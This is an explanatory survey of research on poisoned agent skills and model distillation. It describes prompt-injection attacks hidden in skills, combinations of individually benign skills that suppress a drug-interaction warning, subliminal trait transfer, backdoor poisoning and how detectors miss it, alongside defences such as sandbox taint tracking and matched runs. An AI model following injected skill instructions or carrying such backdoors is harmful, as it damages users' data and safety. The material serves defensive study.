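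| Agent and model | Immediate harm | Delayed harm | Refused the immediate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 65.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8 | 45.8 | 0.6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9 | 51.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 25.3 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0 | 42.4 | 3.2 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8 | 32.8 | 20.0 |
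| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 37.8 |

Opus 4.7 looks much safer than the other models, but partly because it often did not open the poisoned file. When it did, the attacks succeeded about 41% of the time, whether the harm was immediate or delayed. An agent that uses its skills more fully could therefore be more exposed to these attacks.

The delayed attacks are a problem for B's plan of trying a skill on twenty spreadsheets, because the trial would look normal and the skill would change afterwards. Agents also recognised these attacks less often. Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.3% of the immediate attacks but only 2.1% of the delayed ones.

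B also might not notice from the quality of the work that a skill is poisoned. GPT-5.4 completed 45.3% of the tasks with clean skills and 47.7% with poisoned ones. Opus 4.7's completion rate fell from 61.4% to 47.6%, apparently because its refusals also kept it from using the sound parts of the skills.

These rates apply once a poisoned skill is installed, and Ning and colleagues chose conditions that favor an attacker. For the immediate attacks, they used only files that agents had opened in at least 30% of ordinary runs. A model designed the attacks and could revise them when a detector flagged them. Cruder poisoned skills on a real registry might succeed less often than these, and ones tuned to a single agent might succeed more often.

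### Skills that do harm only together

Checking skills one at a time can miss attacks that depend on combining them. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents such attacks. In one, three skills help a doctor review prescriptions. The first gives less prominence to drugs the patient recently stopped taking, the second lowers the severity rating of interactions with those drugs, and the third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. Each change is defensible, but together they keep a warning about a severe drug interaction from reaching the doctor.

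In the formal definition, every modified skill must pass a security check by itself. Let $h(\mathcal{A}^*)$ be the harm an agent does on some realistic request with all $m$ modified skills installed, and $h(\mathcal{A}^{*\setminus i})$ the harm after somebody restores skill $i$ to its original version. The attack must then satisfy

$$h(\mathcal{A}^*) > \tau, \qquad h(\mathcal{A}^{*\setminus i}) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \varepsilon \ll \tau .$$

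In words, the harm is serious with the full set and nearly disappears when any one of the changes is missing.

Zhu and colleagues produced 213 such cases from real ClawHub skills and ran them on three agent systems with eight models. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average, ranging from 76.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% with Qwen 3 72B. But the collection kept only cases that had already worked, so the average measures how well successful attacks transfer to other agents. An attacker's first attempts would fail more often.

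A further test on sets of three skills provides evidence that the harm depends on the combination. Restoring one skill to its clean version cut the attack's success rate to between 13% and 18%, and restoring two cut it to single digits. The definition therefore doesn't hold in every case, but testing one modified skill among clean ones would seldom have revealed any harm. Even scanners that examined all the skills in a set together approved more than 80% of the sets.

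The attacker needs several skills installed on the same agent. A firm that installs a whole bundle from one publisher puts them all there in a single decision, but nobody has measured how often attackers get several skills onto one agent through real registries.

Skills could also combine to produce a wrong result without an attacker. Suppose A's skill moves rows with unreadable dates to a second sheet for someone to check, and a skill from another publisher adds up the first sheet. Both work as described, but B's total leaves out the moved rows. Such accidents are plausible because Zhu and colleagues required every change to have a justification that a well-meaning developer could have written. Their experiments don't show how common these accidents are.

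A single skill still seems to be at fault here. A skill that drops low-priority alerts is over-broad if it does so where the priorities are unreliable, and the earlier definition of over-breadth covers this if a context includes the other skills on the agent. But this means that nobody can tell from a skill's files alone whether it is safe. The same skill may be safe for A but not for B, and whether it is safe for B can change whenever B installs something else. If B has 20 skills, adding one more creates 20 new pairs and 190 new groups of three. B could hardly test them all, but it could test the combinations that its regular jobs use.

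## Training one model on another's output

A firm that doesn't want to keep checking how twenty skills work together could put A's knowledge into B's model instead. It would collect many of A's finished jobs and train the model to do what A did. This is distillation, and it usually goes like this:

1. Somebody chooses the prompts, for example 50,000 untidy spreadsheets, each with a request to clean it.
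2. A's model answers them with plain text or whole trajectories. If A's firm allows it, B's firm can also get the probability that A's model gave to every possible next token.
3. B's firm filters out answers it doesn't want to teach.
4. Training software gives B's model a prompt and the beginning of A's answer. It then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gives A's next token a higher probability.
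5. The software repeats this for every token of every answer, often going through the whole set two or three times.

For each answer, the software is lowering

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of A's answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that B's model gives that token when its parameters are $\theta$.

Each adjustment slightly changes a great many parameters, and each parameter contributes to many behaviours, so nobody can later isolate A's rule about duplicate orders and delete it. Many firms use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. B's firm could remove the add-on, but B would then lose everything A had taught it, good and bad.

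A skill affects B through the meaning B finds in its text. Distillation instead trains B on A's answers, so any regularity in those answers can change B's parameters, including ones that no reader would notice.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025. They instructed a model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any answers that referred to the trait and trained another copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, this copy also showed a preference for owls.

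*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, they found it for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix). They also transmitted traits through computer code, and misaligned behaviour through written-out reasoning on mathematics problems.

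In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with new kinds of data, such as lists of names or minerals, answers to common-sense questions and summaries of news stories. They used word rules and a second language model to remove references to the animal, then trained students on 10,000 examples per task. As a control, they trained other students on data from a teacher with a neutral instruction. Every task passed on at least some preferences, but unevenly. For example, news summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time but did not pass on one for giraffes.

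*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a skill can pass from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher, a version of Qwen3.6-35B, counted letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. In the best set-up, a student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions reached 59.8%, 32.5 points above the untrained model. A control student stayed at 26.6%.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) is a closer case for B. The teacher, an agent that preferred one unsafe action, produced trajectories on safe tasks that did not call for that action. A student trained on the keyword-filtered trajectories still inherited the preference, while a control teacher trained on random tasks produced a neutral student. A keyword filter catches less than a careful reader would, so some visible traces of the preference may have remained.

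### Why the content of the data may not matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which a simplified case makes easy to follow. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same parameters $\theta_0$, and training has moved the teacher a small distance $\Delta_T$. For an input $x$, let the matrix $J_x$ describe how the model's outputs change when its parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J_x\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters move by

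$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \lVert J_x \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The last expression cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. This holds for any input $x$, even one unrelated to what the teacher learned.

The theorem applies only when the teacher and student start with the same parameters, the changes are small and the student takes a single training step. With sampled text instead of exact output values, it holds only on average. It also gives the direction in which the student's parameters move but not how far, so the step may be too small to change any behaviour. In the owl experiment, the teacher was given an extra instruction and its parameters never changed. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover that result, though it makes it less surprising.

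A second experiment by Cloud and colleagues fits the theorem better, and two groups repeated it in 2026. The teacher and student are small neural networks, each with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student starts with the same parameters as the teacher had before training, sees only random noise, and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then recognises digits far better than chance (10%), although nobody has trained its digit outputs.

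In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this 100 times with many training steps. The students averaged 55% accuracy, ranging from 26% to 76%. On 78% of the steps, the adjustment pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each adjustment, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students matched the three extra outputs about as well as before.

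Giving the teacher and student the same starting point was not enough if training then moved the teacher too far from it. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, trained teachers at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 94.3 | 54.3 |
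| 0.001 | 96.2 | 49.9 |
| 0.003 | 96.6 | 27.5 |
| 0.01 | 94.8 | 10.4 |

The last teacher was as good at digits as the first, but its student learned nothing from it. Chauhan and Shah warn that the threshold is specific to their small network, so B's firm couldn't use it to decide whether two language models have drifted far enough apart.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct explanation for language models. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, in a roughly constant direction. Training on the teacher's answers builds a similar shift into the student. When the researchers cancelled the teacher's shift but kept the instruction, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the shift without the instruction, the preference transferred. Undoing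 the student's shift removed over half of the effect, so the explanation seems largely right but incomplete.

### Which limits still hold

The first result was reassuring in one respect, because the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Data from GPT-4o had almost no effect on Qwen. The same limit held in the letter-counting experiment of *Beyond Owls*, where a student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. This fits Blank and colleagues' explanation, since different models represent the same concept with different directions. But an attack described below works across unrelated models.

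The training method also affects how strongly a student picks up its teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues varied the rank of the LoRA add-on, which sets how much the add-on can learn. The untrained Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred wolves, it did so 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. These results may not apply to commercial services, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning works.

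Even where transfer occurs, it can depend on the standing instructions. At rank 32, the wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues left out the standard Qwen instruction used in training. They conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. But the instability also means that if B's firm tests a model under the wrong instructions, it could miss a trait that appears in daily use.

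Transfer also varies between models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. Accidental transfer is therefore far from certain in any given case, but an attacker could choose conditions that favour it.

### How much poisoned data it takes

B's firm might mix A's answers into a much larger set from other sources, hoping to dilute anything harmful. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether dilution works against backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The study came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

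The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers trained 72 models in all, three for each of 24 configurations.

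Whether the poisoning worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. A hundred were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model on its standard training set, and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. It held too in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a finished model's behaviour, where a backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

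Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent take a particular action in a particular situation may need more examples.

Dilution may work better against a general preference. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data to make a model favour a person, country or religion. Using 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 was about as effective as using 4,000 in 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered. A plausible reason is that clean data never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor, whereas every clean answer can weaken a general preference. B's firm can't tell which kind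 of attack to expect, so it shouldn't rely on dilution.

### Do backdoors survive distillation?

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attacker wrote the poisoned examples. In distillation, A's model may have a backdoor that A's firm doesn't know about, and the question is whether B's model will pick it up from that model's answers.

A backdoor in the teacher model often does not pass to a student trained on its output. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that earlier kinds of backdoor mostly do not transfer. The student learns from the teacher's answers to chosen prompts, and a rare trigger is unlikely to appear in those prompts. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that backdoors which make a model refuse requests transfer only weakly through generated text. They transferred substantially better when the student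 also learned from the teacher's probabilities, which contain information about likely answers the teacher didn't give.

But De Muri and colleagues also designed backdoors around the data likely to be used for distillation, and these survived in four families of models. Some made the student comply with requests it should refuse, and others changed the content of its answers. *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors, like capabilities, can also pass to a student through unrelated text.

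When the prompts contain a trigger, the student may learn a new backdoor from the examples instead of inheriting the teacher's, which complicates the comparison. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tested this in three model families with 3,000 prompts, 5% of which contained the trigger. It measured how much more often the student refused after the exact trigger than after similar phrases. In the Qwen family, which had the smallest student, the backdoor depended on the teacher, mostly through the teacher's text.

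B's firm can therefore lower the risk by choosing the prompts itself and training only on text. This helps most against a backdoor that A's firm has inherited by accident. An attacker who can guess what B's prompts will look like is more likely to get around these precautions.

### Whether reading the data can ever be enough

The argument against relying on inspection is that inspectors judge examples by their meaning. The number experiments suggest that two sets of examples can look equally innocent to any reader and still train different preferences into the same model. If so, an inspector judging by meaning could not tell the safe set from the harmful one. When SkillX turned trajectories into skills, the harmful actions were visible in the original records, but random-looking numbers may show a reader nothing suspicious at any stage.

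*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a method that transfers a bias by selecting examples from an existing dataset, so nobody has to write harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues' attacker did something similar with genuine trajectories, although in that case the resulting skill was at least a text that B could read.

The conclusion that inspecting content can never suffice is too strong if taken literally. A's preference reaches B's model only through the data, so the data must differ somewhere. Suppose A's preference makes a phrase appear in 51% of its answers instead of 50%. No reader could notice this in a single answer, but over 50,000 answers it adds 500 occurrences, about 4.5 times the standard deviation expected from chance. B's firm could detect the difference if it knew which phrase to count and had answers from an unbiased teacher to compare.

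Draganov and colleagues came close to giving the defender this knowledge. They trained a classifier on real poisoned examples to label each example as clean or as promoting one of four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so individual examples carried a weak signal. But filtering with this classifier stopped only one of the four attacks. Even when a language model was told exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

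Analysing the training data together with the model may work better than reading the data alone. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the adjustments that training on the data would make to the model correlate with the shift applied to the teacher. This is a promising basis for an audit, but Hadley and Gultepe already knew which shift to look for.

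**Using a different base model.** If B's firm builds on a model unrelated to A's, it will probably avoid effects like the one in the number experiments, but it may not avoid others. Draganov and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B to write short answers to ordinary questions, removed visible references to the target, and trained other models on 20,000 of the answers. The table shows how often each student then named the target as its favourite.

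| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Control students trained on clean data never named either. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models from different companies have learned the same faint associations between wording and subjects, which would explain why the teacher and student don't need to start from the same model. The attack was easier because the whole dataset came from the poisoned teacher, but the same would be true for B if it learned only from A.

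**Rewriting the data.** Another model can reword every answer, which should remove telling phrases. Draganov and colleagues tested this with four targets and two students, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Across the eight cases, the students named the target an average of 36% of the time after rewriting, compared with 58% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data. That drop of more than a third seems worth having, though the paper describes the reductions as marginal. B would still have a strong preference that its firm never chose.

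The firm must also trust the model that does the rewriting, because B's model now learns from the rewriter's wording. Blank and colleagues observed their mechanism in paraphrased data too. Rewriting works only for content with several acceptable forms, such as an explanation, so the firm can't use it on the figures in a ledger.

**Testing the trained student.** B's firm wants to know how its model will behave, so it could test the model instead of examining the data. Direct questions, such as what the model likes best, worked well against the plain version of Draganov and colleagues' attack. A judging model found something odd in every evaluation of the poisoned student, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. Petri, an automated system that questions a model at length, hardly distinguished between the two students. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared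 only after a trigger. Cryptographic theory allows for backdoors that no practical test of a model's answers can find.

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the parameters, so the firm doesn't have to guess what it is. Their method, STIFLE, trains the same starting model separately on several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task. It averages the resulting changes in the parameters and gives less weight to directions in which the changes vary between tasks:

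$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta .$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average change, and $S$ measures how much the changes vary in each direction. Skills should vary across datasets because different tasks need different skills, while a hidden preference should affect every dataset in much the same way. So $\hat u$ should point mostly toward the preference.

For each of the ten tasks in the test, Egan and colleagues estimated this direction from the other nine. Subtracting the right amount of it from the student's parameters removed the animal preference without lowering task performance. Changing the parameters much further along the same direction made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let a firm identify the preference.

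B's firm would need several kinds of data from A and would have to train a model on each. Egan and colleagues used only Qwen2.5-7B with small LoRA adapters, and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task. They haven't tested the method on backdoors, which may not affect every dataset in the same way.

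## Testing a lesson before relying on it

Most lessons reach B as skills, and B's firm can test a skill much more easily than it can test a model it has already trained. It can read the files, or have software or another model read them. It can run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where mistakes do no lasting damage, and record what happens. It can also measure a language model's internal signals while the model reads the skill.

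Reading a lesson covers every line, including steps that no trial would reach, but it doesn't show whether a suspicious step will ever run or what it will do. A sandbox run shows real effects, but only of the steps the agent took that time. Internal signals can show that a passage strongly influences the model, but the instructions the model is supposed to follow also influence it strongly.

### Why reading raises so many false alarms

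Words such as "run" and "send" are normal in a skill, so a harmful instruction does not stand out as it would on a web page. Xiao and colleagues counted 1.89 instruction words per 100 tokens in harmless skills, against 0.58 in ordinary outside text. A filter based on wording missed 95% of attacks placed in a skill's description, which already reads like guidance.

Scanners inspect a skill before installation and approve or flag it. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source scanners on 80 malicious and 60 sound skills. They ran the Cisco scanner both with and without a language model.

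| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Sound skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 of 80 | 17 of 60 |
| YARA with public rules | 73 of 80 | 49 of 60 |
| Cisco, rules only | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 |

YARA flagged 91% of the malicious skills but also 82% of the sound ones, so an alarm from it is almost no evidence that a skill is malicious. Two of the three tools raised more alerts on average for sound skills than for malicious ones. The language model made Cisco's results worse, but it was small, with 8 billion parameters. Some of the alarms on sound skills may have been correct, because many of those skills came from a curated list that the researchers had not checked themselves.

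The larger test in *MalSkillBench* (2026) used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 sound skills. The best scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 sound ones. VirusTotal flagged only 4 sound skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can also make malicious skills that evade install-time scanners at high rates and still work.

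### Following data out of the sandbox

Ji and colleagues also built SkillDetonate, which evaluates a skill by its effects. It monitors the boundary between programs and the operating system, which every program has to cross to open a file or use the network.

1. An agent loads the skill in a sandbox and follows its instructions. If the skill writes further instructions while it runs, the agent receives those too.
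2. When the agent or a script opens a file on a list of sensitive files, such as stored passwords, the software supplies a marker instead of the contents.
3. The software tracks the marker. Once a program has read marked data, everything it writes afterwards counts as marked, even if the program compresses or encrypts it. The language model also sees only the marker, so the software can recognise the data if the model repeats it.
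4. The software raises an alarm if marked data goes to an outside address that the firm has not approved. It also raises one if the skill changes files outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

Replacing real data with a marker works well for passwords, which a spreadsheet skill has no reason to read. It seems harder for the customer data in the spreadsheet, because the skill has to clean that data and cannot clean a marker.

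SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of synthetic attacks, averaged over original and disguised versions, and 87.3% of 622 real malicious skills. The sound skills in the test were all synthetic, and it raised false alarms on 2% of them. When Ji and colleagues switched off the tracking, it caught nearly as many attacks (95.8%), but false alarms rose to 16%. Many sound skills open a sensitive file or use the network, so the software has to check whether the sensitive data leaves.

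The 622 real skills came from a set of 703. Ji and colleagues left out the other 81 because their harmful effects could not occur in the sandbox. If those 81 had been included and SkillDetonate had missed them all, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

Most of the misses occurred because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, which left no harmful effect to detect. The result therefore depends on the model used in the test, since some models follow poisoned skills far more often than others. If the agent in the sandbox is cautious, B's firm could approve a skill that would do harm with another model, so the firm should test with the model B will use at work.

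Truong-Le and colleagues deal with this problem differently, by telling the sandbox agent to skip dangerous steps but record which instruction called for them. If their software can trace a skipped step to the skill's own files, it counts the step as evidence. When they added the sandbox evidence to a model's reading of the skill, the number of malicious skills caught rose from 54 to 63 of 80, and the number of sound skills flagged fell from 21 to 5 of 60.

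One of those five was research-lookup. Its documented installation downloads a script from the vendor and immediately runs it, and the skill sends an access key to the service it uses. A malicious skill might do both. The system gave research-lookup a final malware score of 92 out of 100, although the skill's sandbox score was below the threshold and the system had judged the installation command harmless in one of its findings.

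### Matched runs with and without the skill

An effect seen in the sandbox may not come from the skill. For example, if a file disappears while B is testing A's skill, B's own model may have deleted it as cleanup. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the same task from the same starting state with and without the skill.

Their software first reads the skill to work out what its advertised job requires and which parts of its files might go further. It then builds two simulated environments. The ordinary one contains only what the task needs. The "honey" one also contains a decoy, such as a fake credential, that could set off the suspected behaviour. The agent does the task in each environment with and without the skill, making four runs in all. Let $E_{w,1}$ be the set of completed effects in environment $w$ with the skill, and $E_{w,0}$ the set without it. The effects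 that the software attributes to the skill are

$$\Delta_w = E_{w,1} \setminus E_{w,0}.$$

Comparing $\Delta_w$ for the two environments shows whether the decoy triggered any new effects. The software reports a violation only if the effect is in $\Delta_w$, the skill's files explain it, and the advertised job doesn't need it. If a run never reaches the suspicious step, the result is "unresolved", because the run hasn't shown that the skill is safe.

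SkillSentry tested a skill called Oura Briefing, which, according to its own files, deleted temporary files only after the user confirmed. A scanner that read the skill's files had accepted this claim. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and gave no confirmation. The agent deleted them when it had the skill and left them in place when it didn't. This shows that the skill causes the deletion, but not whether its author intended harm or forgot to write the confirmation check.

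SkillSentry caught 96.1% of the malicious skills in one collection and 94.7% in another, and wrongly flagged 4.2% and 2.3% of the sound ones. When the test left out the runs without the skill, the average false-alarm rate rose from 3.2% to 10%. The results for such reduced versions are mostly round figures such as 76%, 80% and 84%, which suggests that each comes from a few dozen skills. On one of the collections, a full test of a skill took about two minutes and nearly 190,000 input tokens.

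Matched runs can also show whether a skill helps. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with and without carefully written skills on 87 tasks and found an average gain of 16.6 points. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points, depending on the model and the software around it. But *SoK* reports that skills lowered results on 16 of 84 tasks in an earlier version of the test, in one case by 39.3 points. These losses look like good evidence that some lessons were too broad.

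The evidence that skills make agents worse at some tasks is weaker than it looks. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 7,554 runs and found no task with a statistically significant drop after correcting for testing many tasks at once. Each comparison used at most three runs with the skill and three without. If an agent succeeds half the time and the skill makes no difference, the runs with the skill will still have fewer successes in 34% of three-against-three comparisons by chance.

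The reanalysis doesn't show that the skills were harmless either. Zhang and Long calculate that in 58% of the comparisons, the data could not have shown a drop in the success rate, for example because it was already zero. They also found that one agent program added 48 skills of its own in most runs, so the skill under test was often not the only one present.

B's firm would need far more than three runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 60%, it would need about 80 runs with the skill and 80 without. An average can also hide an over-broad rule. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tests each skill on ten programming requirements, starting both runs from identical copies of the environment, and asks whether the ten differences favour one direction more than chance would. If a skill ruins five of the ten and leaves the others unchanged, the test gives

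$$p = \frac{2}{2^5} \approx 0.06,$$

which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The benchmark would class that skill as ineffective, not harmful. B's firm should therefore look at the individual failures as well as the average.

### Watching the model while it reads

Xiao and colleagues' detector, RouteGuard, relies on the idea that a harmful instruction can work only if it draws the model's response towards itself. RouteGuard divides a skill into passages, has an open model respond to several probes, and looks for two signs.

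The first is attention. RouteGuard measures how strongly the response draws on each window of the skill and how strongly it draws on trusted text, such as the user's request. The second sign is in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers with which it represents what it has read. For each window $j$, RouteGuard calculates

$$g_j = \cos(r,u_j)-\cos(r,t),$$

where $r$ represents the response, $u_j$ the window and $t$ the trusted text. A high $g_j$ means that the response resembles the window more than the trusted text. The hidden-state score rises when one window clearly stands out and falls when the values are spread evenly.

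RouteGuard turns the two signs into risk scores $s_a$ and $s_h$ and combines them:

$$S = \alpha s_a + (1-\alpha)s_h .$$

It flags the skill if $S$ reaches a threshold. The weight $\alpha$ gives more influence to whichever sign was more reliable in earlier validation and is clearer for that skill.

Xiao and colleagues compared RouteGuard with seven other skill detectors, using Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the detectors on poisoned skills from *Skill-Inject* and real skills from public repositories. In the table, precision ($P$) is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and recall ($R$) is the share of malicious skills that are flagged. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

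| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 as printed | F1 from precision and recall | Best rival's printed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skill-Inject*, main test | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| *Skill-Inject*, attack inserted as a line | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| *Skill-Inject*, attack in the description | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Real skills | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

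The printed F1 scores cannot be right. F1 is never higher than the ordinary average of precision and recall, even when averaged over several runs, but the first row prints an F1 of 0.75 where that average is 0.61. With the recalculated scores, RouteGuard still leads in three rows, but in the second row its rival MalSkills has higher precision and recall. Combining the two signs seems to add little, since attention alone scores 0.55 on the main test and 0.76 on attacks in the description.

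The paper gives results for two collections of real skills, but every method has the same precision and recall on both, to four decimal places. The paper may have printed one set of results twice.

There is better evidence for a more limited use of attention. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) used a very small model to select the five passages in each skill that it attended to most, then gave only those passages to a larger model to judge. They scanned 134,934 skills on three registries. Of the 131 that reviewers confirmed as malicious, this method caught 109, while the same judge caught 81 when it read whole skills. Of the 82 skills that disguised their purpose, the method caught 68 and the judge reading whole skills caught 37. The harmless text in whole skills seems to have made malicious passages harder for the judge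 to detect. However, the 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods had flagged, so the number that both missed is unknown.

An older attention-based detector, designed for text that should contain no instructions, did little better than chance on skills. This suggests that attention is useful for finding the passages that matter, but another method is needed to determine whether they are harmful.

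### When most alarms are wrong

Even a detector with few false alarms can be wrong most of the time if malicious skills are rare. Let $p$ be the share of skills that are malicious, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of sound skills that it flags. The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

The next table applies this to 10,000 skills, using SkillDetonate's rates ($d=0.87$ and $f=0.02$) and the two confirmed shares of malicious skills from the registry counts.

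| | 0.16% malicious | 1.9% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 16 | 190 |
| Malicious skills caught | about 14 | about 165 |
| Sound skills flagged | about 200 | about 196 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 6.5% | 46% |

These figures come from different datasets. The 87% was measured on real malicious skills, the 2% on synthetic skills that were sound, and the shares of malicious skills come from separate counts on different registries. The 2% is uncertain because it rests on three alarms in 150 tests. If the tests are treated as independent, that result fits a true rate of about 0.4% to 5.7%. At the lower share of malicious skills, that range would mean that between about 2% and 25% of alarms are correct.

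False-alarm rates can vary much more than this between collections. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a scanner called Skill Vetter, running on OpenClaw, flagged 3.9% of the sound skills in one collection and 49.5% in another. A firm can't assume that a published rate will hold for the skills it wants to install.

A detector can avoid most false alarms if it flags only the clearest cases. Etteib and colleagues set a strict threshold for their registry scan, which produced only 359 flags for review. Reviewers judged 131 of these skills malicious and 27 sound. Another 80 were tools for security testing, and the reviewers could not agree on the other 121. Counting only the malicious and sound skills, 83% of the alarms were correct. If every disputed skill were sound, the figure would be 47%. In the laboratory test, however, the strict threshold caught only 11 of 21 malicious skills.

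A second test also helps if it makes different mistakes. Two independent detectors with SkillDetonate's rates would both flag about 12 of the 16 malicious skills and 4 of the 9,984 sound ones, so 75% of the skills flagged by both would be malicious. Real detectors are not independent, because an installation command like the one in research-lookup could set off both. Even so, only 3 of the 133 skills flagged by both of Etteib and colleagues' methods were false alarms, compared with 20 of those flagged only by the attention method.

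The harm from a false alarm depends on who acts on it. If B can choose among many spreadsheet skills, it loses little by rejecting any that SkillDetonate flags. At the lower share of malicious skills, a skill that passes the test has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of being malicious, down from 1 in 625 before the test. But a registry that removed every flagged skill would wrongly remove harmless skills from about 200 publishers to get rid of 14 malicious ones.

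### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose B's firm runs A's skill on 300 files in a sandbox and finds nothing wrong. If the skill fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of files, the chance of 300 clean runs is $(1-\varepsilon)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%.$$

After 300 clean runs, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. By the rule of three, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ clean runs, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes 3,000. Even a 1% rate would mean ten bad files in every thousand, which may be too many if each one deletes genuine orders.

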